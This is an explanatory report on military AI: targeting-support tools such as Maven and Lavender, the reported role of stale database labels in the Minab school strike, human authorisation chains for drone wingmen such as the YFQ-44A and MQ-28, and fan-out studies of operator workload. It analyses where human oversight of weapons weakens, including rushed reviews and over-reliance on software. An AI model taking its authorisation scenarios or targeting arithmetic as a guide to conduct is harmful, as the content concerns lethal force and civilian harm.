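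CSET groups Delta with the Gospel and Lavender because all three use data, software and AI to support decisions, usually about targets. The grouping is fair, but Delta's mark for a howitzer's position is much easier to verify than Lavender's score for how likely a man is to be a militant. That may be one reason Delta has caused less controversy. Its users face a different danger: a false or outdated report now reaches all of them at once, and officers who see the same mark may each assume that someone else has confirmed it.

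### Iran: what Maven did in Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven to prepare targets for the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Maven combined more than 150 data inputs, and its output included recommended targets for the first day, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

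Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, wrote on 11 March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could reduce processes that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds, but didn't say which processes. Officials involved in a later Pentagon inquiry made a narrower and more modest claim to Bloomberg. They said that staff in past conflicts took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one fitted the operation's aims, and that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

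Both claims are about preparing a decision, not how long a commander took to make one. Under US doctrine, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all take part in approving a target. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven is now used between the first intelligence and the later stages of review. Nobody has published how long those later stages took for any Iranian target.

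US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 10 November Hegseth put the total at more than 13,000, quoted in RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026). He gave no breakdown, and there is no independent count. CSET says only that news reports and Centcom's statements suggest AI tools made the pace possible. A thousand strikes in a day also require aircraft, missiles and target files that analysts built over years, so the total doesn't measure how much Maven contributed.

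In March, three weeks into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that making Maven a "program of record" would give it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were in session. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Drop Site News counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

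The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Donald Trump at one point blamed Iran without evidence. But within days of the strike, US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Hegseth then announced a command investigation under a general from outside Centcom (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Cooper said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports.

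Nobody outside the government has seen the result. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed CNN's finding that a final phase of the investigation had not begun after months (*Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike*, 2026). Other officials told Bloomberg that the command investigation was nearly complete. In October a Pentagon official said it was continuing, while Hegseth's advisers were telling staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completion,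 which gives the Pentagon a reason not to call the work complete.

The Pentagon had still not stated the causes by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which draws on an article in The Atlantic.

The best available account of those causes therefore comes from unnamed officials in the investigation, who told Bloomberg that small failures had accumulated. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017 walls and new entrances separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The site was still labelled a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven,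 and it was among the recommended targets for the first day.

The officials also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. Such a check was evidently feasible, but this doesn't show that anyone had ordered or promised one before the war.

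No published official finding attributes the strike to AI. The claim that over-reliance on AI contributed comes from officials describing an unpublished inquiry, who also cite old intelligence, rushed planning and staff cuts.

The only published inquiry is the UN fact-finding mission's September report. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the compound next door (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). It also found that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. As reported there, the mission criticized intelligence and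 verification but made no finding about software. The White House and the State Department rejected the report and attacked the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission.

The UN mission and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg differ on why US forces chose the building. The officials say the database still listed the school as a military facility. The mission says US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Both could be true, but if planners ordered the strike because of a new, false tip, correcting the database would not have stopped it.

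### Bad data, bad recommendations and permissive rules

A wrongful strike may result from false information, from software that draws a poor conclusion from good information, or from people who accept too much risk. Investigators can tell these causes apart by asking which single change would have prevented the strike.

| Explanation | What went wrong | Test | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | A database lists a school as a military site. | Correct the entry and run the software again. | Dated changes to the entry, satellite images, analysts' remarks and a copy of what the software received |
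| Bad recommendation | The data show a school, but the software proposes it as a target. | Give the same data to analysts without the software. | Software version, scores, rankings, rejected options and any warnings on the screen |
| Permissive rules | Staff can see that a target is doubtful, and the rules allow the strike anyway. | Apply stricter rules to the same file. | Orders, confidence thresholds, limits on civilian deaths, and the name and time of each approval |

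If the officials' account is right, bad data explains most of what happened in Minab. Given a false label, Maven's recommendation was predictable, and a planner with a paper list might have made the same one. In 1999, with no modern AI adviser involved, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners used outdated maps and databases that did not show the embassy at its new address. Several layers of human review missed the mistake.

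The false label only partly explains the strike. Somebody decided how recent the intelligence on a target had to be and which checks planners could skip to meet the deadline. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine in recent years. The reviews were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the error.

A photo caption in the Fox News article puts two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, but witnesses told Drop Site that the explosions came in quick succession. A 40-minute gap might have given Centcom time to look at the damage before the second missile hit. The launch records would show whether there was such a gap.

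The reporting on Lavender points more towards permissive rules. If staff did measure an error rate of about 10% and commanders still approved the system for general use, they knowingly accepted those errors. Bad recommendations may also have contributed, for instance if engineers trained the software on data about people who were never militants. The Israeli military could largely settle the argument over whether reviews took 20 seconds by releasing the times at which officers opened and approved each file. Those times would give an upper limit on the length of each on-screen review, but they wouldn't show how carefully the officer read.

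### More targets for the same reviewers

Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. No armed force could add trained reviewers that quickly.

When software supplies more targets than a headquarters' fixed staff can check, the headquarters has to delay reviews, shorten them, give harder targets more time than simple ones, or turn some targets away. To use invented numbers, suppose ten reviewers work eight hours a day and spend 30 minutes on each target, and so check 160 a day between them. If new software starts supplying 400 a day, their headquarters can let 240 unchecked targets pile up daily while the intelligence behind them ages. It can cut each review to 12 minutes. Or it can allow four minutes for each of 300 simple targets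 and 36 minutes for each of 100 hard ones.

Selective review is the most sensible of these, but it fails when the data make a hard target look simple. If a database listed a school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the school would probably go in the four-minute group. Reviewers could reduce this danger by fully checking a random tenth of the simple targets. A single mislabelled school would still have a 90% chance of missing the full check. But if the list held 20 mislabelled sites, the reviewers would have about an 88% chance of checking at least one, and could then stop to find out how many others there were.

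A long list of targets doesn't by itself make 20-second reviews necessary. At that speed, one person could review Lavender's 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day could spend five minutes on each name and finish in 39 days. Five minutes is still very little time to decide whether a man is a lawful target, and real verification might take days. But if Israeli officers did spend only 20 seconds on each name, a shortage of staff hardly justifies it.

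Centcom's planners had chosen many of their targets before the war began, so nobody had to review all 1,000 on the first day. But officials cited by Bloomberg say that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time for final checks. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose specialists review targets, by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, who would have needed more than 83 hours to spend five minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Maven had saved hours of work on the target lists, and Centcom could have used some of that time to check what each building was now used for.

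## How a pilot and uncrewed aircraft divide the work

An air force has to decide in advance which jobs the pilot will do and which the software will do, because a drone flying in formation with a crewed aircraft may fire on what it finds. US Army helicopter crews faced this question before fighter pilots did.

### Apache crews and their drones

Scout helicopters used to look for targets on behalf of the heavier AH-64 Apache attack helicopter. When the Army retired its OH-58D Kiowa Warrior scouts in 2017, it put RQ-7 Shadow drones in their place, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. What an Apache crew can do with a drone depends on the "level of interoperability" between them. A NATO standard defines five levels, each of which adds to the one before:

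| Level | What the helicopter crew can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's images or data through somebody else, such as its ground station |
| 2 | Receive them directly from the drone |
| 3 | Point the drone's camera and work its other equipment |
| 4 | Direct its flight, except for take-off and landing |
| 5 | Launch and land it as well |

The crew of an AH-64E, the current Apache, can work at level 4. Suppose enemy tanks are waiting behind a ridge. At level 2, the crew can watch the drone's video of them on a cockpit screen but must radio its ground operator for a different view. At level 3, they point the camera themselves. At level 4, they can also send the drone to the far side of the valley by setting new points on its route. If the drone has a laser, it can mark a tank for the helicopter's missile, and the crew can fire from behind the ridge without seeing the tank directly.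 A person decides to fire in all of these cases, but at the lower levels someone else has chosen what that person sees.

Each step up the scale also gives the crew more to do. At level 4, two people flying a helicopter close to the ground must also look after a second aircraft. Major General Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation centre, calls the Shadow a great platform but says it didn't bring the integration the Army needed. He remembers that the old scout crews "knew how to maneuver" and did not call him every two seconds. He wants drones that share sensor information with one another and move around a threat without consulting the cockpit about every report. The five levels don't measure that ability, so a drone that needed constant steering and one that needed almost none could both count as level 4.

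### Giving a goal instead of a route

Baker describes mission autonomy, software that turns a broad instruction into tactics and manoeuvres. It lets a pilot give a drone a goal instead of a route. A fighter pilot who wants to know whether enemy aircraft are over a strait might plan the drone's route by entering ten points on a map. If a warship's radar comes on near the sixth point, he has to notice the danger and redraw the rest. With mission autonomy, he marks the strait, sets a boundary and asks for a report on any aircraft there, and the software steers the drone around the ship.

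A pilot who gives a drone a brief order saves time, but the software must then decide every detail he leaves out, such as how close to approach, how much fuel to keep in reserve and whether to turn on the radar, which would help the drone detect objects farther away but also reveal its position. Some of these decisions matter long before anyone considers firing. A drone that points its radar at a foreign fighter or crosses a disputed border to save fuel may look like an attacker, and the pilot might learn what it did only from the other side's reaction.

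Requiring a person to approve every shot doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because no shot is involved. The pilot can reduce the risk by setting limits beforehand. "Search the strait, stay 20 kilometres from the coast and keep the radar off" leaves the software much less to decide than "search the strait". The more detailed order also takes longer to enter, and a pilot in a hurry may leave the limits at whatever somebody chose before the flight.

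### Flying well and judging well

Delegating manoeuvre makes sense only if software flies well. The best-known evidence that it can comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Eight teams wrote programs to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights. When the trials ended in August 2020, the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It had learned through reinforcement learning, playing enormous numbers of simulated fights and adjusting itself according to the scores.

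The contest favoured the program in some ways. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position, which real sensors can't always provide. The program also flew head-on at the pilot and fired at close range, a tactic that pilots avoid in training because the aircraft might collide.

DARPA's next trials used a real jet, the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. Programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, at distances down to about 600 metres. DARPA said the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights, but did not say which side won. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, flew in the jet in May 2024, according to Military Times' *Shield AI unveils X-BAT autonomous vertical takeoff fighter jet* (2025). Hivemind, from the US company Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems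 in 2021, is one of the programs that have flown the X-62A. It now also flies some of the Air Force's new drones, though its code may have little in common with the program that won in 2020.

AlphaDogfight's programs did not have to decide whether to fight, which is the hardest question, because the other aircraft was always an enemy to be shot down. Each fight also ended quickly with a clear score, so a program could learn from a vast number of them. A pilot who meets an unknown aircraft has to work out whether it is a fighter, an airliner with a broken transponder or a decoy. The crew of the USS Vincennes hit their target, but it was an airliner they had mistaken for a fighter. The pilot also has to know whether his rules allow him to fire, and whether a shot would start a battle that his commanders want to avoid. Nobody can score millions of those decisions in a simulator, because the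 right answer often depends on facts that come out later or on what another government does next.

### One shot, step by step

The US Air Force is trying to combine the machine's flying with a person's judgment in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The first two models, both from US companies, are Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance. The Y marks a prototype, and the production versions do not have it in their names.

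Suppose an F-22 pilot is guarding a stretch of sea, with a YFQ-44A drone 40 kilometres ahead of him. The Air Force keeps its procedures secret, but its statements and the accounts of its tests are enough to reconstruct fairly well how the drone would come to fire a missile.

1. The pilot gives an instruction. He marks an area on a cockpit display, tells the drone to look for aircraft there and sets limits, such as a border it must not cross. Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22, describes an open interface that one of its pilots used to send directions to a drone in flight.
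2. A data link carries the instruction to the drone. Because the pilot isn't steering, he can tolerate a delay of a second that would make a remotely piloted jet hard to handle. A link that fails altogether is a more serious problem.
3. Mission autonomy software turns the instruction into tactics. It divides up the area, chooses a speed and height, and decides where to point the sensors.
4. Flight autonomy software makes the aircraft follow the chosen path and keeps it stable. It also handles take-off and landing.
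5. The drone reports a track, meaning the position, height, speed and direction of something its sensors have picked up, probably with an estimate of what it is. The track may also come from another aircraft.
6. The software reports that it is in a position to attack and asks for permission. Alternatively, the pilot decides to attack before the drone asks, and chooses whether to use its missile or his own.
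7. The pilot authorises the shot. To do so responsibly, he has to be satisfied about what the other aircraft is, whether his rules allow him to attack it and whether any friendly aircraft is in the way.
8. The drone releases the missile. Its software passes on the target's position and launches when the conditions are right. The missile receives updates for part of its flight, then switches on its own radar and homes in, and by then nobody can call it back.

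The U.S. Air Force promises in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and reserves every decision to release a weapon for a human operator. In the same statement, General Dale White, who manages some of the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, says that CCAs can carry out the launch sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person picks the target and the software handles the launch, though how much the person has decided then depends on the parameters.

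If the drone and its target are closing head-on at 900 kilometres an hour each, and the drone needs 20 seconds to reach a firing position, they will be 10 kilometres closer when it fires. In that time the target might turn for home, or an airliner might appear behind it. A narrow authorisation would lapse in either case, and the drone would need a new one. A broad authorisation, which might cover any fighter in the area for the next five minutes, would make the drone an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. The Air Force calls CCAs semi-autonomous, and its promise appears to exclude such a broad authorisation, but it has not said publicly which parameters a pilot may set.

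The "human operator" doesn't have to be a fighter pilot either. In August 2026 the U.S. Air Force tried out portable control stations from five companies, for use on the ground in an expeditionary camp. An operator there would be safer than the pilot and wouldn't also have to fly a plane, but would know the situation only through data links.

### Different companies' software on one aircraft

Mission autonomy and flight autonomy are separate programs, and on a CCA they may come from competing companies. They work together through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that every supplier of CCA mission software must follow. The mission software sends requests for manoeuvres and sensor settings in an agreed format, and each aircraft's own systems carry them out in their own way. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture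 for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), this lets the Air Force change the mission software without extensive work on the aircraft. It also keeps the Air Force from depending on a single company. By June 2026, six companies were competing to supply the software.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, said in February that tests with several partners had proved that the service was not locked in to one vendor. At that point the evidence covered only one program on each aircraft, Sidekick from Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42A and Hivemind on the YFQ-44A. The tests showed that two companies could build to the same standard. A stricter test of interchangeability would fly both programs on both aircraft.

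There is some supporting evidence from elsewhere. Shield AI (2026) lists a General Atomics drone, a Navy target drone and an Airbus helicopter among the aircraft on which Hivemind has worked along A-GRA's lines. But Defense Daily's *Shield AI Flies Hivemind Autonomy Pilot Software On Airbus, Kratos Target Drones* reports that the company described its work on the Navy drone as a step towards interfaces that comply with the standard, so moving the software to a new aircraft evidently still takes engineering.

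A common standard doesn't make different programs behave alike. If two programs were told to guard the same area, one might send the drone far ahead of the fighter while the other kept it close. Both would comply with A-GRA, but a pilot who had trained with one could badly misread the other. Software updates can cause the same problem within a single program. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that Shield AI expects the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a sortie, change the software overnight and fly again the next day. Engineers could then fix a dangerous fault within hours, but the drone might also react differently from the day before, and Baker's main request was for drones whose reactions his crews can predict.

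### What the test flights showed

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A that October. Neither had yet flown under a fighter pilot's direction, so General Atomics used an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, as a stand-in. The company says an F-22 pilot controlled the Avenger from the cockpit in October 2025. Breaking Defense's *In a first, F-22 pilot controls wingman drone from cockpit* (2025) describes this as the first known demonstration of its kind for the F-22.

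Mission autonomy software began flying on the CCAs themselves in February 2026. Sidekick controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands. General Atomics said the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. That claim is hard to assess without a figure or a list of the commands. Later that month, Hivemind first flew on a YFQ-44A and handled mission changes in flight, according to the company statement cited in Taylor (2026), *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*. That spring a YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert, and the type did not fly again for about a month.

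In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. According to Anduril's account in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired. Anduril didn't say where the operator was.

The target was digital and the missile was inert, an Air Force spokesperson says in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Inert normally means that a missile has no live warhead. The test showed that a person's order could pass through the drone to the missile, and that the missile could leave the aircraft safely. It is much weaker evidence that the drone can find and identify a real aircraft, because its software was given the track. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the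 Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target", but with no object in the sky to reflect its radar, it was presumably following simulated data.

The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November, also at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). This time the missile came from a bay inside the aircraft. A drone with its missiles inside is harder for radar to detect, whereas the YFQ-44A has to carry them under its wings (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The difference matters for survival in combat but adds little to the evidence on how people and software share the work. By the end of 2025, drones from Turkey and Australia had fired at physical target aircraft rather than digital ones (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120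 AMRAAM Missile*).

Crewed fighters flew beside both American models in the summer of 2026, but their pilots didn't control the drones (Centrum.cz's *Anduril a F-22 Raptor*). That changed in early October, when an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A with broad instructions. The drone's software worked out how to follow them, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*). This is the closest public match to the first four steps of the chain. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the tasks (Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*), so outsiders can't tell how broad the instructions were. The software would have a great deal to work out if the instruction were "intercept that aircraft", but almost nothing if it were "turn to this heading and climb". The test also doesn't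 show how many drones a pilot could manage, because it used only one.

Shield AI later said that Hivemind had carried out the F-22 pilot's directives and, within three weeks of that flight, had also enabled several CCAs to fly in formation and practise tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*). The formation flew on 26 October, and the company announced it in November without saying how many aircraft or which models took part. The F-22 flight tested whether a drone could follow a pilot, while formation flights like this one test whether drones can coordinate with one another. A fighter pilot at war would need both at once, with real missiles aboard, and the Air Force has not yet announced a test that combines them.

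An uncrewed aircraft still needs most of the people on the ground who get a crewed one into the air. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes a July exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in which airmen serviced, refuelled and relaunched YFQ-44A drones and loaded inert missiles. The drones also flew alongside crewed aircraft.

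### Emerald Flag and the plan for 1,000 aircraft

The next test is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida in December 2026. Two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As had flown about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida by 3 December. The Air Force had not released any results by then (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the unit that experiments with CCAs, said in September that the test would be the first live demonstration of a CCA chain from end to end. The drones would also join older and newer fighters in a combined attack on enemy air power for the first time. According to La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026), the force is due to find a threat, share its track, confirm that it is a valid target, assign an aircraft to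 attack it and complete the attack, with human authorisation where required. "Live" here means that real aircraft will fly, not necessarily that a drone will launch a missile.

Bartlett expects a small event and hopes it will build trust as well as answer technical questions, such as whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works. But pilots can come to trust a drone because it behaved well in a few scripted runs. More informative results would include how often the drones misidentified an aircraft, how often pilots noticed, and how long each pilot spent on an authorisation.

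The Air Force awarded production contracts for both models in June without waiting for those results. It plans to have 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and a fleet of 1,000 in all. Its earlier goal was more than 150 by the end of the decade.

The budget would have to grow quickly for the Air Force to reach 500 CCAs. Helfrich says the drones have met a goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A, which averages about $83 million, so each would cost roughly $28 million. The Air Force has asked for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in fiscal year 2027, which would pay for about 36 if all of it went on aircraft. Leaving aside any that earlier budgets cover, the service would then need to buy around 116 a year under the next four budgets, at about $3.2 billion a year. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the House has passed a bill that would cut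 nearly $137 million, or about a tenth, from the $1.37 billion requested for CCA research and development.

### In Australia, on land and at sea

Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, has been tested with a different division of work. On 8 December 2025, over the Woomera range in South Australia, an MQ-28 fired an AIM-120 missile and destroyed a jet-powered target drone (Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (2025)). It flew with two crewed aircraft, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner that carries a large radar and a team of operators. In Boeing's account, the fighter found and tracked the target, while an operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the drone and authorised the shot. Boeing still calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement"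 in ASDNews' *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2025), so a company's use of "autonomous" may not mean that a weapon was fired without human approval.

Putting the decision in the E-7A has clear advantages, because the operator doesn't have to fly, has colleagues to consult and can see a much wider area than a fighter pilot can. But the decision also depends more on information from elsewhere. The operator authorising the attack relied on the Super Hornet's track, and a mistake in passing it on could have sent the missile after the wrong aircraft.

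Control of the drone also changed hands during the flight, and Trevithick and Altman report that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps aim to pass control of their CCAs back and forth. Each handover would need a clear rule on who may authorise a shot, or two people could each assume that the other was watching the drone. The MQ-28 isn't part of the US CCA programme, but D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* that it has flown with an American F-15EX during that exercise in the Pacific.

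Ground formations have needed far more human attention, because a robot crossing a field may meet a ditch that its camera can't see until the robot is nearly in it, while a drone at 10,000 metres has little to run into. In the summer of 2020, US Army soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado tried out modified Bradley armoured vehicles, each of which controlled two robotic vehicles converted from old troop carriers. Two soldiers in the back of the Bradley worked each robot, one driving it by remote control and the other operating its sensors and weapon. The person who would decide to fire therefore sat behind armour at some distance from the enemy, looking at a screen and handling only one robot. This kept every movement under close human control, but it took four soldiers to operate two robots.

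At sea, the Navy has kept the decision to fire on a crewed ship and moved the sensors elsewhere. In April 2021, during an exercise off California, the destroyer USS John Finn fired an SM-6 missile at a target far beyond the range of its radar. Officers said that a mix of crewed and uncrewed systems had located the target without turning on a radar that might have revealed them. The destroyer's crew could question the report but could not check it by observing the target themselves.

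Uncrewed ships can carry missiles too. In September 2021 the Pentagon released video of the Ranger, a supply vessel it had converted to sail without a crew, firing an SM-6 missile from a launcher on its deck. If such a ship goes to war with nobody aboard, the nearest person who can stop a launch will be on another vessel or ashore.

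## How many machines one person can direct

The F-22 pilot who directed a YFQ-44A in October 2026 had only that one drone to direct. If all 1,000 drones in the US Air Force's planned fleet flew at once, they would need 500 pilots directing two each, or 200 directing five each. Robotics researchers estimate this ratio with a measure called fan-out, the number of machines one person can direct at the same time.

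### Working out fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's neglect time as how long it can go without a person's attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to correct the problem, including the time spent working out what is wrong.

Suppose a robot travels in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Planting more trees would shorten its neglect time, which is how long it can work without a person's attention. Neglect time therefore depends on the task and the surroundings as well as on the machine. A drone patrolling empty sea might need nothing for ten minutes, while the same drone near an air-defence battery might need a new instruction every half minute.

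Suppose a drone has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15. Each cycle lasts 75 seconds and takes up 15 seconds of the pilot's attention, or a fifth of it. If he moves from one drone to the next without a pause, he can deal with five before the first needs him again. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

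The 1 is the drone he is dealing with while the other four look after themselves.

This leaves out the time a drone spends waiting for help. The pilot may be busy with another drone, or he may not have noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add that delay to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

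| Invented case | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones only, no waiting | 60 s | 15 s | 0 s | 5 |
| Drones only, with waiting | 60 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| Pilot also flies his own aircraft | 60 s | 30 s | 15 s | 2.3, so about 2 |

The doubled interaction time in the last row is illustrative rather than measured, and allows for a pilot who keeps stopping to check his own height, fuel and surroundings.

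### Why the formula gives an upper limit

In the example each drone takes up 20% of the pilot's time, so five drones with no waiting would keep him busy for the whole flight. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep the pilot 60% busy and four 80%, so by that rule he should have three, even if no drone ever has to wait.

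The formula also assumes that the drones will need attention at evenly spaced times, which won't be true against an enemy. A radar that switches on may threaten all five drones at once. If each needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention, the last waits a minute, and at 900 kilometres an hour it flies 15 kilometres in that time. Waiting time also tends to rise with the number of drones, so a figure measured with three drones can't safely be used for six.

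Crandall and Cummings (2007) also state that their work on robot teams assumes the robots are far from the operator and perform independent tasks. Neither assumption fits a fighter formation very well. The pilot may face the same missiles as his drones, and one drone may jam a radar to protect another that is about to attack that radar.

Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich point out that engineers can lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Likewise, a pilot could probably "control" a dozen drones circling somewhere safe. A claim about how many drones one person can direct means little without a measure of how well the drones did their jobs.

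Olsen and Goodrich suggest two ways of measuring fan-out directly. Researchers can add robots until the team stops improving, or they can give someone more robots than she can use and count, at intervals, how many are working acceptably. Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it is spent thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore rearrange the fan-out equation to calculate interaction effort from the measured fan-out and the time each robot stays active.

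### Simulator studies

Estimates from earlier simulations of how many aircraft one operator could control ranged from 1 to 12, depending on how automated the aircraft were. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to know how far waiting time would lower these estimates. They had 12 people, mostly officer cadets or serving military personnel, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences, without also having to fly an aircraft. The drones already had routes and targets, but the operators had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, which was 7 times in an easy half-hour session and 13 times in a hard one.

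Drones waited mostly because operators hadn't noticed a problem. This waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds while an operator worked out a solution and 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, while others let a drone fly into a threatened area without trying to redirect it. In the hard sessions, including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator.

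One version of the software armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Waiting still cut the predicted fan-out by 36%. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and they struggled more than anyone else. Only three people used each version, so one or two weak operators could have greatly affected the result. Still, the experiment suggests that extra advice can take up the attention it was supposed to save.

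Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, put five experienced military helicopter pilots in a simulated attack helicopter. The pilots did not have to fly. They assigned 44 tasks to drones, and the number of drones gradually rose to seven. Occasionally they were instructed to look at a particular drone on the map, and cameras recorded how quickly their eyes found it. A pilot who knew where the drone was would look almost straight at it.

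The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.80 with three, which the researchers take as a sign that awareness falls beyond two drones. They had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven. But the median fell to 0.54 seconds with four drones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. There were only seven responses with three drones and six with four. The pilots also had more practice by the time the later drones appeared, which might have hidden a real decline in awareness.

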